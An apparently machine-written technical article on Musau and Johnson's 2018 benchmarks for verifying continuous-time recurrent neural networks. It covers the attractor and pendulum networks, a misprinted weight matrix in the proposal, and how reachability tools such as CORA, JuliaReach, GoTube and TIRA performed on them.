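# Patrick Musau and Taylor Johnson's benchmarks for verifying continuous-time recurrent neural networks

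## Continuous-time recurrent networks and the 2018 proposal

In a recurrent neural network, neurons pass their outputs back to one another, so what the network does now depends on what it did earlier. Most recurrent networks update in steps, one for each word or measurement that comes in. In a continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN), each neuron instead holds a number that changes smoothly, at a rate set by a system of coupled differential equations. Engineers have used CTRNNs to steer robots, recognise gestures and imitate physical systems from recorded data. Before such a network goes into a machine that could hurt someone, it would be good to prove that it never does certain unsafe things. Researchers in formal verification try to produce such proofs by computer.

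At a workshop in Oxford on 13 July 2018, Patrick Musau and Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University proposed two CTRNNs as verification benchmarks. *Verification of Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks (Benchmark Proposal)* (Musau and Johnson, 2018) describes one network that imitates a system settling at the origin (the attractor benchmark) and another that imitates a damped pendulum driven by an outside force (the pendulum benchmark). They filed the proposal under the category "Academic" and rated its difficulty "High", with some reason, since both verification tools they tried, Flow\* and C2E2, had failed.

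A proposal could be accepted even if its verification attempt had failed, because the workshop, ARCH (Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems), exists largely to collect problems. In its *Call for Submissions* for the first meeting, in Berlin in 2014, ARCH set out to build a curated set of benchmarks from academia and industry. In *Non-linear Continuous Systems for Safety Verification (Benchmark Proposal)*, Sogokon, Ghorbal and Johnson (2017) explain that the field wanted such a set because verification tools are hard to compare objectively, since they differ in which equations they accept and how much they leave to the user. Shared problem sets had already led to large improvements in automated theorem proving and in SAT solving, the search for values that make a logical formula true.

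In its 2018 call, ARCH asked for benchmark problems that were "not necessarily yet solvable", described in enough detail for others to attempt them. Reviewers were to weigh relevance, clarity, and whether verification could show something that simulation could not. The 2014 criteria had also included whether a benchmark was roughly within the scope of known methods, but the 2018 list omitted this. The committee accepted all nine submissions, according to the editors' preface to the proceedings of ARCH (2018).

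### The equation

For a network of n neurons, Musau and Johnson write one equation per neuron:

duᵢ/dt = −uᵢ/τᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(uⱼ + θᵢ) + Iᵢ(t)

Here uᵢ is the state of neuron i, and the left-hand side is its rate of change. The term −uᵢ/τᵢ is a leak. On its own, it makes the state decay towards zero, falling to about 37% of its value in a time τᵢ, the neuron's time constant. The sum is the total input to neuron i from all the neurons, itself included. The activation function f, usually the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) or the similar logistic sigmoid, maps any number into a limited range. The weight wᵢⱼ sets how strongly, and in which direction, neuron j acts on neuron i, and the bias θ shifts the point around which f responds. Iᵢ(t) is the external input. Together, the right-hand sides form a vector field, a function that gives the direction and speed of change at each state.

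The formula puts the receiving neuron's bias θᵢ inside f, but the matrix version that Musau and Johnson give a few lines later, du/dt = −u/τ + W f(u + θ) + I(t), pairs each sending neuron with its own bias θⱼ. This mismatch doesn't affect the benchmarks, since neither has a bias inside f. The role of the time constant τ also varies between papers. Musau and Johnson divide only the leak term by τ, so a large τ makes the decay negligible without slowing the other terms. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, a survey of the wider family by Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026), multiplies the whole rate of change by τ, so a large τ slows everything down.

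As a worked example, suppose a single neuron feeds back to itself, with τ = 2, w = 1, θ = 0.1, a constant input of 0.1, f = tanh, and a starting state of 0.4. The leak contributes −0.4/2 = −0.2, the feedback contributes tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.462, and the input adds 0.1, so the state rises at about 0.362 per unit of time. Euler's method, the simplest way to simulate a differential equation, treats that rate as constant for a short step. With a step of 0.1, the new state is 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.362 ≈ 0.436. The rate there is 0.372, so the next step gives 0.473. The first result is slightly off because the rate changed during the step. The true value is nearer 0.437, and smaller steps reduce the error.

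A single neuron behaves simply, but Razzaq and colleagues recount an analysis by the cognitive scientist Randall Beer in which networks of only two neurons could settle at a point, cycle for ever, or end in one of two resting states depending on where they began. They also cite a 1993 theorem by Funahashi and Nakamura that a large enough CTRNN can follow any smooth dynamical system as closely as desired for a finite time. The theorem does not guarantee how a particular trained network will behave.

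### What simulation leaves open

A simulation follows one trajectory from one starting state. Musau and Johnson simulated their attractor network from 100 starting points in a square, and every run behaved well. But the square contains uncountably many points, and these runs alone do not prove that the network behaves well from the rest.

Neighbouring trajectories of a smooth equation stay close for a while. 100 safe runs can therefore provide information about the trajectories between them if there is a bound on how fast neighbours can drift apart. That bound must hold across the whole region, and computing it requires proof rather than testing. Testing is still the quicker way to find violations, since one bad run is enough to cast doubt on a safety claim. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, describe how the team behind one tool, CORA, combined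 the two in that year's ARCH competition. The team simulated random runs to look for violations and, if they found one, checked that run again with a rigorous method, because "simulations are not sound".

### Sets instead of single runs

The rigorous method is reachability analysis, which moves a whole set of states forward in time. In *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, Qian and Platzer (2026) define a reachability problem by an initial set X₀ of states, a vector field, and a time horizon T, which is the length of time to analyze. They require the vector field to be polynomial. The function tanh is not polynomial, but Sogokon and colleagues note that one can often rewrite such terms as polynomials by adding variables. The reachable set R contains every state that the system can occupy between times 0 and T when it starts in X₀. A safety problem also specifies a set U of unsafe states,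 and the system is safe up to time T exactly when R and U share no states.

Nonlinear differential equations rarely have closed-form solutions, so R usually can't be written down exactly. Tools instead compute an over-approximation, a set that contains all of R and possibly more. A method is sound if the set it computes is guaranteed to contain every reachable state. If a set computed by a sound method does not intersect U, then R does not either, so no start in X₀ leads to an unsafe state before time T.

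For the single neuron, we can find such a set without solving the differential equation. If the initial set is every state from 0.4 to 0.5, we can guess that all trajectories stay between 0.4 and 0.55 for the next 0.1 units of time. Within that range, the leak lies between −0.275 and −0.2, and the feedback lies between tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.462 and tanh(0.65) ≈ 0.572. With the input added, the rate of change lies between 0.287 and 0.472. Every state therefore rises by at most 0.0472, to no higher than 0.5472. No trajectory has time to reach 0.55, so the guess was right. At the end of the step, all states lie between 0.4287 and 0.5472.

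The true set at that moment runs from about 0.437 to 0.539. The computed set is wider because the calculation pairs the strongest leak with the weakest feedback, and the weakest leak with the strongest feedback, although no single state has either combination. If the unsafe states are those above 0.6, the calculation still proves the neuron safe for this step. If they begin at 0.545, the neuron is still safe, but the computed set overlaps the unsafe one and the calculation is inconclusive. In the terms of Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, such a method is sound but incomplete. Its computed set contains every reachable state but may also contain states that no trajectory reaches, so an overlap doesn't show that the neuron can become unsafe.

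To cover a longer horizon, a tool repeats the step, using the computed set as its new starting set. The resulting chain of over-approximations is called a flowpipe (Musau and Johnson write "reachtube"). Error from each step carries into the next. With two or more neurons, the tool adds further error because it has to enclose a complicated shape in a simple one. For example, if a square set of states turns through 45 degrees during a step, the smallest upright box around it has twice its area, and the next step starts from that box. This growth of error, called the wrapping effect, is a large part of why a flowpipe that starts out tight can become too loose to be useful.

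Also, even if a method is sound on paper, a program that implements it may not be. Qian and Platzer built a tool that independently checks the output of reachability programs, and used it to find soundness bugs in two implementations.

By this scheme, the 2018 proposal is a little thin. It gives the vector fields and some starting states, but no unsafe set for either network. Sogokon and colleagues, by contrast, had published 65 problems, each with initial states, unsafe states and a known proof of safety. Musau and Johnson mainly left others to try to compute the flowpipe.

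### Why these networks

Musau and Johnson began their case for CTRNNs with what verifiers could do in 2018. Most handled feed-forward networks, where signals run one way from input to output, with piecewise-linear activation functions such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once it is known which side of zero each neuron is on, the whole network is linear, so a verifier can in principle work through a finite, though possibly enormous, number of cases. Musau and Johnson point out that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. Recurrent networks tend to use tanh or the sigmoid because these often work better there than the ReLU, but tanh has no linear pieces, so it can't be split into cases in this way.

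A CTRNN avoids this difficulty, at least in principle, because it is already a system of differential equations. Researchers who verify physical systems had been building tools for such equations for years, and those tools can accept a CTRNN as input without any special handling of neurons. Using them seems to be the best idea in the proposal, though Musau and Johnson's own attempts showed that verification remains hard.

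The other reason was that Musau and Johnson wanted to keep their models small, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a popular recurrent design, has four times as many trainable parameters as a classic recurrent network with the same number of hidden layers. They acknowledged a drawback of their choice. The number of variables in a CTRNN grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and the number of connections grows with its square, while networks in practical use can have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. They also hoped that CTRNNs might prove superior to other architectures if researchers learned to verify them, but the paper does not test this.

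Musau and Johnson wrote in 2018 that they knew of no verification approach for recurrent networks. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) trace the work since then. In 2019 Akintunde and colleagues unrolled a recurrent network into a long feed-forward one, which takes computation that grows exponentially with the number of steps. In 2020 Jacoby and colleagues looked for invariants, properties of the network's state that hold at every step however long it runs. Others bound the state step by step, much as in the neuron example. Lin and Hong (2026) do this for both ReLU and tanh in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, but find that error still feeds back through the recurrent connections and builds up over time.

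These verifiers are for networks that update in discrete steps. Razzaq and colleagues show that discretizing a CTRNN with τ = 1 using Euler steps of length 1 gives an ordinary recurrent network, because the leak exactly cancels the old state. But a proof about the discrete network does not carry over to the continuous one, because it doesn't cover the error of the Euler step or what the continuous network does between steps.

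### The link to neural ODEs

Work on continuous-time networks continued under a different name, neural ordinary differential equations, or neural ODEs. In June 2018, a month before the Oxford workshop, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, proposed replacing a network's sequence of layers with a differential equation, dz/dt = g(z), where g can be any suitable neural network. The idea of a continuous network was much older, and *Dissecting Neural ODEs* (2020) traces it to continuous-time recurrent networks of 1983. Chen and colleagues dropped the fixed form of those recurrent networks, with its leak and weighted sum.

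A CTRNN without inputs is thus a neural ODE whose g has a particular form, and a tool that handles neural ODEs in general should work on it. The attractor benchmark already has this form. The pendulum benchmark has a driving force that varies with time, so its right-hand side depends on time as well as the state. If the force is a known function of time, the standard remedy is to add a clock as another variable, with dt/dt = 1, as Sogokon and colleagues mention. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, including Musau and Johnson, compared tools for neural ODEs in 2022 and included the attractor network under the name Fixed-Point Attractor (FPA).

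## The two benchmark networks

Musau and Johnson reprinted the weights of both networks from earlier papers. The attractor's weights come from *Synthesis of recurrent neural networks for dynamical system simulation* (Trischler and D'Eleuterio, 2015), and the pendulum's from *Dynamic recurrent neural network for system identification and control* (Delgado, Kambhampati and Warwick, 1995). The pendulum weights match the original to within 0.0001. One of the attractor's matrices differs from the original, and a network built from Musau and Johnson's version would diverge from the origin instead of converging to it.

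### The attractor benchmark

The first network approximates the motion of a point q = (q₁, q₂) in a plane, given by dq₁/dt = −0.2q₁ and dq₂/dt = −0.3q₂. Both coordinates decay exponentially, so every trajectory approaches the origin. These equations can be solved exactly without a neural network, so the network's error is easy to measure.

Trischler and D'Eleuterio built the network in two stages. They first trained an ordinary feed-forward network to reproduce the vector field. Given a point q, the network computes a velocity A tanh(Bq + θ). The matrix B and the biases θ turn the two coordinates of q into three hidden values, and the matrix A turns the tanh of those values into a velocity. They sampled 250,000 points, compared the network's velocities with the true ones, and adjusted A, B and θ by gradient descent.

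The second stage is pure algebra. Let y be the two outputs, which should follow q, and let h = By + θ be the three hidden values. The outputs should move at the velocity that the feed-forward network computes, so dy/dt = A tanh(h). Since θ is constant, the rate of change of h is B times that of y, which gives dh/dt = BA tanh(h). The second equation contains only h, so the hidden neurons need no signal back from the outputs. Stacking y and h into one state u of five neurons gives

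du/dt = −u/τ + W tanh(u)

where W has A in its top right block, BA in its bottom right block, and zeros elsewhere. The network must start with its hidden neurons at h = Bq + θ for the chosen starting point q.

This derivation does not use the leak term −u/τ, but the standard form of a CTRNN includes it, so Trischler and D'Eleuterio made it negligible by setting τ to 10⁶. They found they could usually lower τ by several orders of magnitude with little effect on accuracy.

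The resulting network imitates the original system well. Musau and Johnson ran 100 simulations of 20 seconds each, starting from points with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and the largest distance from the true trajectory was 9.57 × 10⁻³. Trischler and D'Eleuterio reported an error of 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ per second of a 40-second run, which works out to a similar 0.012. The small biases also move the resting point slightly, to about (0.0005, −0.001).

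Trischler and D'Eleuterio's 2015 accuracy figures are inconsistent. They give the largest error in the vector field as 8.9 × 10⁻⁵, but their mean squared error of 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ implies a root-mean-square error of about 0.0027, and a maximum can't be smaller than that. They may have reported the square of the maximum, which would make the maximum about 0.009. The weights seem consistent with this, since at the point (1, 0), where the true velocity is (−0.2, 0), they give about (−0.195, −0.005), an error of 0.007.

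### The misprinted matrix

Both papers print the same A, with rows (−1.20327, −0.07202, −0.93635) and (1.18810, −1.50015, 0.93519), and the same θ, (−7.56499 × 10⁻⁵, 1.34708 × 10⁻⁴, −6.24925 × 10⁻⁶). They differ on B:

| Row of B | Trischler and D'Eleuterio | Musau and Johnson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21464, −0.10502 | 1.21464, −0.07202 |
| 2 | 0.12023, 0.19387 | 1.18810, −1.50015 |
| 3 | −1.36695, 0.12201 | 1.18810, −1.50015 |

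Only one of the six entries is the same. The other five in the proposal are copies of entries in A. For example, −0.07202 comes from A's first row, and 1.18810 and −1.50015 are the first two entries of its second row.

To see what this does to the network, look at small states. For a small number z, tanh(z) is close to z, so near the origin the outputs follow dy/dt ≈ ABy, apart from a tiny constant due to θ. If the network imitates its target, AB should be close to a matrix with −0.2 and −0.3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With the 2015 B, the top left entry is

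(−1.20327)(1.21464) + (−0.07202)(0.12023) + (−0.93635)(−1.36695) ≈ −0.190

and the whole product has rows (−0.190, −0.002) and (−0.016, −0.302). Its eigenvalues, the rates at which small deviations grow or shrink along particular directions, are about −0.19 and −0.30. Both are negative, so the origin attracts. With the proposal's B, the rows of AB are (−2.660, 1.599) and (0.772, 0.762), and the eigenvalues are about +1.09 and −2.99. This is a saddle: states approach the origin along one direction and leave along another. A small deviation in the outgoing direction grows tenfold in about 2.1 seconds.

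In the 2015 paper, Trischler and D'Eleuterio also report that the largest eigenvalue of W has magnitude 0.302. The nonzero eigenvalues of W are those of AB, so this value agrees with their B and rules out the other B.

The misprint probably happened in the write-up. Musau and Johnson could not have got their simulation results from a saddle, so they must have run something much closer to the 2015 network. They released the benchmarks as Simulink, Matlab and SpaceEx models, and there is no good reason to assume those files contain the error. But anyone who types in the matrices from the proposal will be verifying a different system, and the mistake is hard to notice from later papers. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues refer readers to the proposal for the attractor's architecture and print no matrices. NNV's *Neural ODEs*, a tutorial for a verification tool that Musau and Johnson helped to write,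 shows dots in place of the weights.

There is some indirect evidence that the error did not spread. The second and third rows of the proposal's B are identical, so the second and third hidden neurons would change at the same rate and the gap between them would stay fixed. *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) plots the attractor network after 2 seconds, with these neurons at about 0.36 and 2.4. The NNV tutorial starts them at 0.523 and 0.5. If Sayed and colleagues used the same start, the gap grew, so their model can't contain the misprinted matrix.

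### Five equations, two-dimensional motion

The way Trischler and D'Eleuterio built W has a consequence for anyone choosing an initial set. Multiply the equation for the outputs by B and subtract it from the equation for the hidden neurons. The tanh terms cancel, leaving

d(h − By)/dt = −(h − By)/τ

With τ = 10⁶, the quantity h − By takes about eleven and a half days to decay substantially, so it changes by one part in 100,000 over a 10-second run.

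Trischler and D'Eleuterio reached nearly the same conclusion by an approximate argument. They predicted that h would drift away from By + θ at a steady rate equal to the length of θ divided by τ. For a related network with two attractors, they predicted a rate of 4.7756 × 10⁻⁶ and measured 4.7757 × 10⁻⁶.

The benchmark has five equations, but its motion is two-dimensional. Three combinations of the states, c = h − By, stay effectively constant at their starting values, and the outputs follow dy/dt ≈ A tanh(By + c). The training covered only c = θ. For any other c, the outputs follow a different vector field, whose resting point is generally not the intended one.

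The resting point is sensitive to c. With the 2015 weights, raising only the first hidden neuron's starting value by 0.01 moves the resting point by about (−0.064, 0.043). Suppose the initial set is a box around a correct starting state, with an independent error of up to 0.01 in each of the five neurons. The resting points then spread to about 0.13 from the centre in each output coordinate, about thirteen times the initial error. All these states are reachable, so a sound tool has to include them, and its flowpipe can widen here without being loose.

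The NNV tutorial uses a box of this kind, with ±0.01 in all five states. Its centre isn't a correct starting state either. The outputs start at (0.215, −0.586), so with the 2015 weights, the hidden values should be about (0.32, −0.09, −0.37), but the tutorial sets them to (0.8, 0.523, 0.5). With the 2015 weights and τ = 10⁶, the run from the centre would settle near (−1.4, −2.2).

The tutorial nevertheless leads users to expect the box to shrink as the system converges. This may be because a comment in its code gives the leak as −x, equivalent to τ = 1, which would wipe out differences in c within seconds. The comment may only be a generic description of a CTRNN, but the two versions are very different systems. Sayed and colleagues use a leak of 10⁻⁶, in line with the 2015 paper, and their plots show outputs near (−1.2, −0.6) after 2 seconds. With the 2015 B, those outputs would correspond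 to hidden values of about (−1.39, −0.26, 1.57) on a correct trajectory. The plotted hidden values are about (−0.73, 0.36, 2.4), so this run also seems to have started away from c = θ.

The computed sets may still be sound for the equations and box that the tool received, but they mostly describe the network in states where it was not trained to imitate anything. To test the imitation, a user can choose a set of outputs and calculate the hidden values from it, or substitute h = By + θe^(−t/τ), which is exact for a correct start, and verify two equations instead of five.

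### The pendulum benchmark

The pendulum's angle φ from the vertical obeys

ml² d²φ/dt² + v dφ/dt + mgl sin φ = I(t)

where I(t) is the outside torque, the mass m is 2 kg, the length l is 1 m and the damping coefficient v is 1 kg m²/s. The terms on the left represent inertia, friction and gravity. Delgado and colleagues used the same equation for a robot arm with a single joint. They wanted a network that could learn the arm's behaviour from data and then help a controller cancel out its nonlinear part.

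Their network has five neurons:

du/dt = −u/τ + W tanh(u) + Γ I(t)

The vector Γ holds one input weight per neuron, so the same torque can affect each neuron differently. The state of the first neuron is the network's estimate of the angle. Musau and Johnson give these parameters, with one row for each receiving neuron:

| Neuron | W, from 1 | from 2 | from 3 | from 4 | from 5 | Γ | Starting state |
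|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4684 | −2.4994 | 0.4211 | −0.2848 | 0.1995 | −0.0050 | −0.0097 |
| 2 | 1.3615 | 0.0642 | 0.0413 | −1.8925 | −1.6608 | −0.2111 | −0.0065 |
| 3 | −0.8185 | −0.9241 | −0.0743 | −0.1264 | 0.1484 | 0.1689 | 0.0171 |
| 4 | −0.3257 | 1.2319 | −1.0997 | 0.2192 | −0.8547 | 0.0645 | −0.0097 |
| 5 | −1.2444 | 0.4396 | −0.5466 | 1.7342 | −0.5953 | −0.0413 | 0.0025 |

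Delgado and colleagues treated the pendulum as a black box. They drove it with random noise for 20 seconds and trained the network on the recorded inputs and angles using chemotaxis, which tries random changes to the parameters and keeps those that reduce the error. The root-mean-square error was 0.0064 on the training input and 0.0069 on an unseen sine wave. The first entry of Γ came out close to zero, which makes physical sense because torque changes the pendulum's angle only by first changing its speed.

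The proposal gives no value of τ for this network, but Delgado and colleagues set it to 1 for every neuron. In their stability analysis, the network's slowest-decaying oscillation near rest and without a torque has eigenvalues −0.226 ± 3.148i. The real part gives the rate of decay and the imaginary part gives the speed of the swing. The pendulum's own equation gives −0.25 ± 3.12i, so the network swings with a period of 2.00 seconds against the pendulum's 2.01, and its swings die out slightly more slowly. If a user instead used τ = 10⁶ from the attractor benchmark, the real part of every eigenvalue would rise by almost exactly 1, and the network's resting state would become unstable, with oscillations growing at a rate of 0.774.

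### The claim about chaos

Musau and Johnson drove the pendulum and the network with sums of two sine waves, with periods of 2.5 and 5 seconds, and found that the two angles differed by at most 2.16 × 10⁻³. They concluded that the network represented a "chaotic system" with high fidelity. A forced damped pendulum can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between starting states grow until long-term prediction fails. But whether it is chaotic depends on the torque's strength and frequency, and their evidence doesn't show that this pendulum was.

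Their plot covers four seconds, less than one cycle of the slower sine wave. Even a chaotic pendulum is briefly predictable, so we can learn little about chaos from a close match over four seconds. The sine waves have amplitudes of c₁π/2 and c₂π/2, but the proposal doesn't include values for c₁ or c₂. If both are 1, the torque never exceeds about 3.1 newton-metres, whereas holding this pendulum horizontal takes 19.6. The steady swing then stays within about 0.31 radians (18 degrees), according to a small-angle calculation. The pendulum is almost linear at such angles, and a damped linear system under a periodic torque is never chaotic.

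The original training data are similarly limited. In the plots of Delgado and colleagues, the angle stays within about 0.4 radians. The network also can't follow a pendulum that goes all the way round, as chaotic ones often do. The absolute values of the first neuron's incoming weights sum to 3.87, so the five neurons together can add at most that much to its rate of change. With τ = 1, the leak exceeds this once the state passes 3.87 radians, or slightly more under a strong torque, so the state can't grow to the 6.28 radians of a full turn. The evidence shows only that the network is a good model of a gently swinging pendulum.

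### What a tool user must supply

To run a reachability tool on either benchmark, a user has to make several choices that the proposal leaves open:

| Needed for a run | Attractor benchmark | Pendulum benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Take B from Trischler and D'Eleuterio | Printed |
| Time constant τ | 10⁶ | Not printed; 1 in Delgado and colleagues |
| Output | The first two neurons | Not stated; the first neuron in Delgado and colleagues |
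| External input | None | Two sine waves, without amplitudes c₁ and c₂ |
| Initial set | Not stated | A single starting state, no set |
| Time horizon | Not stated | Not stated |
| Unsafe set | Not stated | Not stated |

Musau and Johnson's simulations use specific values, such as the square of starting points and the 20-second run for the attractor, but Musau and Johnson don't set these as verification targets, so later users chose their own. For the attractor, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used an initial uncertainty of 0.01 and horizons of 0.5, 2.5 and 10 seconds, while Sayed and colleagues stopped at 2 seconds. The original square extends 1 in each direction from its centre, so a tool can succeed with an initial uncertainty of 0.01 without covering that square.

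## Reachability tools and their results on the benchmarks

Researchers have tried several reachability tools on the attractor benchmark since 2018. Flow\* and C2E2 failed at first. JuliaReach, GoTube, CORA, NNV and TIRA later succeeded, but only for small initial sets and for at most 10 seconds. The tools differ mainly in the shape they use to enclose a set of states and in how they account for error, both of which matter a lot for these networks.

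### What a rotating box does to a flowpipe

The simplest shape is an upright box, with one interval per neuron, and it is especially prone to the wrapping effect. In the earlier example of a square that turns 45 degrees at each step, the sides of the box grow by a factor of √2 per step. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the sides of the box are 16 times too long.

Shorter steps make this wrapping effect worse. As the steps shrink, the growth factor over one full turn approaches e^(2π), about 535. Most of the tools below therefore use shapes that can turn or bend with the flow.

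### Taylor models, C2E2 and the 2018 failure

Flow\* and JuliaReach use Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial plus an error interval. For the single neuron from earlier, with starting states from 0.4 to 0.5, a tool writes the start as 0.45 + 0.05s, where s lies between −1 and 1. Expanding the equation gives a state of about 0.488 + 0.051s after 0.1 units of time. The tool then picks a trial interval for everything the polynomial leaves out, and integrates the equation with that interval included to check that the error stays inside it.

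The error is at most a few ten-thousandths, so the computed set, like the true one, runs from about 0.437 to 0.539. The cruder interval calculation gave 0.429 to 0.547. The improvement comes from s, which records where each state started, so the tool never pairs the leak of one trajectory with the feedback of another. But polynomials with many variables can have a huge number of terms.

C2E2 simulates a trajectory from the centre of the initial set, then widens it into a tube using a bound on how fast neighbouring trajectories can separate. If the tube touches the unsafe set, C2E2 splits the initial set and repeats the analysis with narrower tubes. The result is sound as long as the bound is valid and the tube covers the simulation's numerical error.

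Musau and Johnson wrote only that neither tool could "deal with the complexity exhibited by our models". They gave no settings or logs, so we can't tell whether the tools ran out of time, returned sets too wide to be useful or rejected the input. They also remarked that verification tools' performance depends on stiffness. A system is stiff if some part of it decays so quickly that a standard solver must keep taking tiny steps, even after that part has died away.

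Stiffness is a poor explanation for the results on the attractor. Its decay rates near the origin are about 0.30 and 0.19 per second, plus 10⁻⁶ for the leak. The fastest is 300,000 times the slowest, a ratio that suggests stiffness, but it is slow enough that Euler's method would remain stable with steps of up to 6.6 seconds. The pendulum network isn't very stiff near rest either. With τ = 1, its five eigenvalues all have negative real parts and add up to −4.92, so no mode decays faster than 4.92 per second.

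For C2E2, the separation bound is a more plausible cause of the problem. Such bounds are often computed from the Jacobian, the matrix of the vector field's partial derivatives. The largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part limits how fast two nearby trajectories can separate. For the attractor near the origin, with the 2015 weights, this is about 1.8 per second. Over 10 seconds, the bound would allow distances to grow by a factor of more than 50 million, whereas the actual spread levels off. If we instead write the network as two equations, the same quantity is −0.19 and the tube shrinks. This explanation is only a guess, because C2E2 can sometimes improve its bounds by changing coordinates.

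### GoTube, zonotopes and the 2022 comparison

GoTube also uses simulations, but its guarantee is statistical. It samples starting points on the surface of a ball of initial states, simulates them, and estimates how much farther the unsampled trajectories might go. It keeps sampling until it has a ball that contains all the trajectories with a chosen probability. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues set the permitted chance of error to 1%. A trajectory can lie outside the computed set, so GoTube isn't sound in the sense used here.

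CORA uses zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre and a list of line segments, and contains every point reachable from the centre by moving some distance along each segment. Two segments in a plane give a parallelogram. If the motion is linear, CORA only has to transform the centre and the segments, so a rotating square stays an exact square. For a nonlinear system, it uses a linear approximation over each short step, bounds the error, and adds that bound as extra segments. The list would otherwise keep growing, so CORA occasionally replaces many segments with a few larger ones, which brings back some wrapping.

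NNVODE, the extension of NNV that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues built for neural ODEs, passes nonlinear equations to CORA. They chose zonotopes with fixed time steps after a trial on a damped oscillator. That method took 34.0 seconds on the smallest model, while three alternatives took 201.7 to 654.0 seconds and produced almost the same sets.

For the attractor, they used an initial uncertainty of 0.01 and gave each run two hours on a desktop computer. The run times in seconds were:

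| Time horizon | Flow\* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Did not finish | 13.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 s | Did not finish | 42.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 10 s | Did not finish | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues called JuliaReach the fastest tool on all the benchmarks and saw no significant difference between it and NNVODE on the attractor, but NNVODE was almost four times as fast there at 10 seconds. JuliaReach produced tighter reachable sets on every benchmark except a linear spiral, and GoTube's were usually the loosest.

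The Flow\* results call for some caution because Manzanas Lopez and colleagues wrote that they were not experts on every tool and tried only about three to five combinations of settings for each benchmark. Flow\* took about 4 seconds on the linear spiral, a network with two equations, but timed out on a version with tanh in its hidden layer. Since the spiral has so few variables, this suggests that the tanh terms caused the timeout.

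JuliaReach also uses Taylor models, though, so they can handle tanh. The two tools ran with very different settings. JuliaReach's polynomials were of first order in the starting state, with at most six terms for each of the attractor's five neurons. The orders listed for Flow\* were 8, 20 and 30, and a polynomial of order 30 in five variables can have 324,632 terms. But Flow\* discards very small terms, and it timed out even at order 8, where the maximum is 1,287 terms, so the settings may not fully explain the timeouts. Still, I would not read the column as evidence that Flow\* can't handle the attractor.

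The initial set was also tiny. If 0.01 is a radius, the box measures 0.02 by 0.02 in the two outputs, or one ten-thousandth of the area of the square from which Musau and Johnson drew their simulations. If every such box took NNVODE 7.5 seconds, covering the whole square over a 10-second horizon would take about 21 hours. That is feasible, though other boxes might be harder than the one tested.

### Mixed monotonicity

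TIRA goes back to upright boxes and tries to make them very cheap. Sayed and colleagues applied it to neural ODEs in 2025 using a property called mixed monotonicity. The method has three steps:

1. Bound the Jacobian over all states that the network might visit. This requires a rough flowpipe from another tool, such as CORA.
2. Use those bounds to build a function g(x, x̂) that equals the vector field when x = x̂. Each component of g must never decrease as the other neurons' entries in x rise, and never increase as any entry in x̂ rises.
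3. Simulate dx/dt = g(x, x̂) and dx̂/dt = g(x̂, x) together, starting x at the lower corner of the initial box and x̂ at the upper corner. The two trajectories give the lower and upper corners of a box that contains every reachable state at each moment.

A single simulation with twice as many variables thus bounds infinitely many trajectories. A rigorous proof also has to bound the simulation's numerical error, which an ordinary solver doesn't do.

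The method's bounds become much too wide when the system rotates, as it does if dx₁/dt = −x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁. The lower bound on x₁ must fall at a rate set by the upper bound on x₂. The width in each direction then grows at a rate equal to the width in the other, so both grow as e^t. After one full turn, the box is 535 times too wide, which is the same factor as the limit for repeated wrapping.

Sayed and colleagues compared TIRA with CORA and NNV 2.0 on the attractor after 2 seconds. They scored tightness in three planes, each showing two of the five neurons, with lower scores for tighter sets:

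| Method | Run time (s) | Neurons 1 and 2 | Neurons 3 and 4 | Neurons 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, full initial set | 13.22 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.13 |
| CORA, boundary only | 109.1 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| NNV 2.0 | 11.98 | 2.52 | 8.74 | 2.43 |
| TIRA, single step | 0.83 | 2.29 | 2.30 | 1.79 |

The boundary method works because the flow of a neural ODE is continuous and reversible, so the boundary of the initial set becomes the boundary of the reachable set. CORA can then follow the ten faces of the five-dimensional box separately, which is slower but gives tighter results. Sayed and colleagues' figure of about 131 times TIRA's running time is for CORA's boundary run. CORA's ordinary run took about 16 times as long as TIRA.

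NNV's score of 8.74 is odd because NNV uses CORA for nonlinear equations. The difference from CORA's score probably comes from settings or from converting one kind of set into another, so it is weak evidence about zonotopes.

### A safety proof for the attractor

In *TNODEV*, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026) built this method into a full verifier. TNODEV first simulates sample trajectories to look for a violation. If it finds none, it computes a box for the final states and checks whether the box lies inside a given safe set. If it doesn't, TNODEV splits the initial set in two and repeats the calculation on each half.

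For the attractor, the initial box extends 0.01 either side of (0, −0.586, 0.8, 0.523, 0.7). The safe set allows the first output to end between −1.29 and −1.23 and the second between −0.70 and −0.59, with similar limits on the hidden neurons. The horizon again appears to be 2 seconds. In a simulation with the 2015 weights, the trajectory from the centre of the initial box has outputs of about (−1.27, −0.64) at 2 seconds, close to the middle of the safe set.

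TNODEV proved the property with each of three rules for choosing where to split. The simplest rule cuts the widest side, and needed nine sub-boxes and 53.78 seconds. A rule that also accounts for how sensitive the vector field is to each neuron needed five sub-boxes and 34.50 seconds. The third rule estimates how the size of the final box changes as the initial box moves. It needed two sub-boxes, but each decision to split requires five extra reachability calculations.

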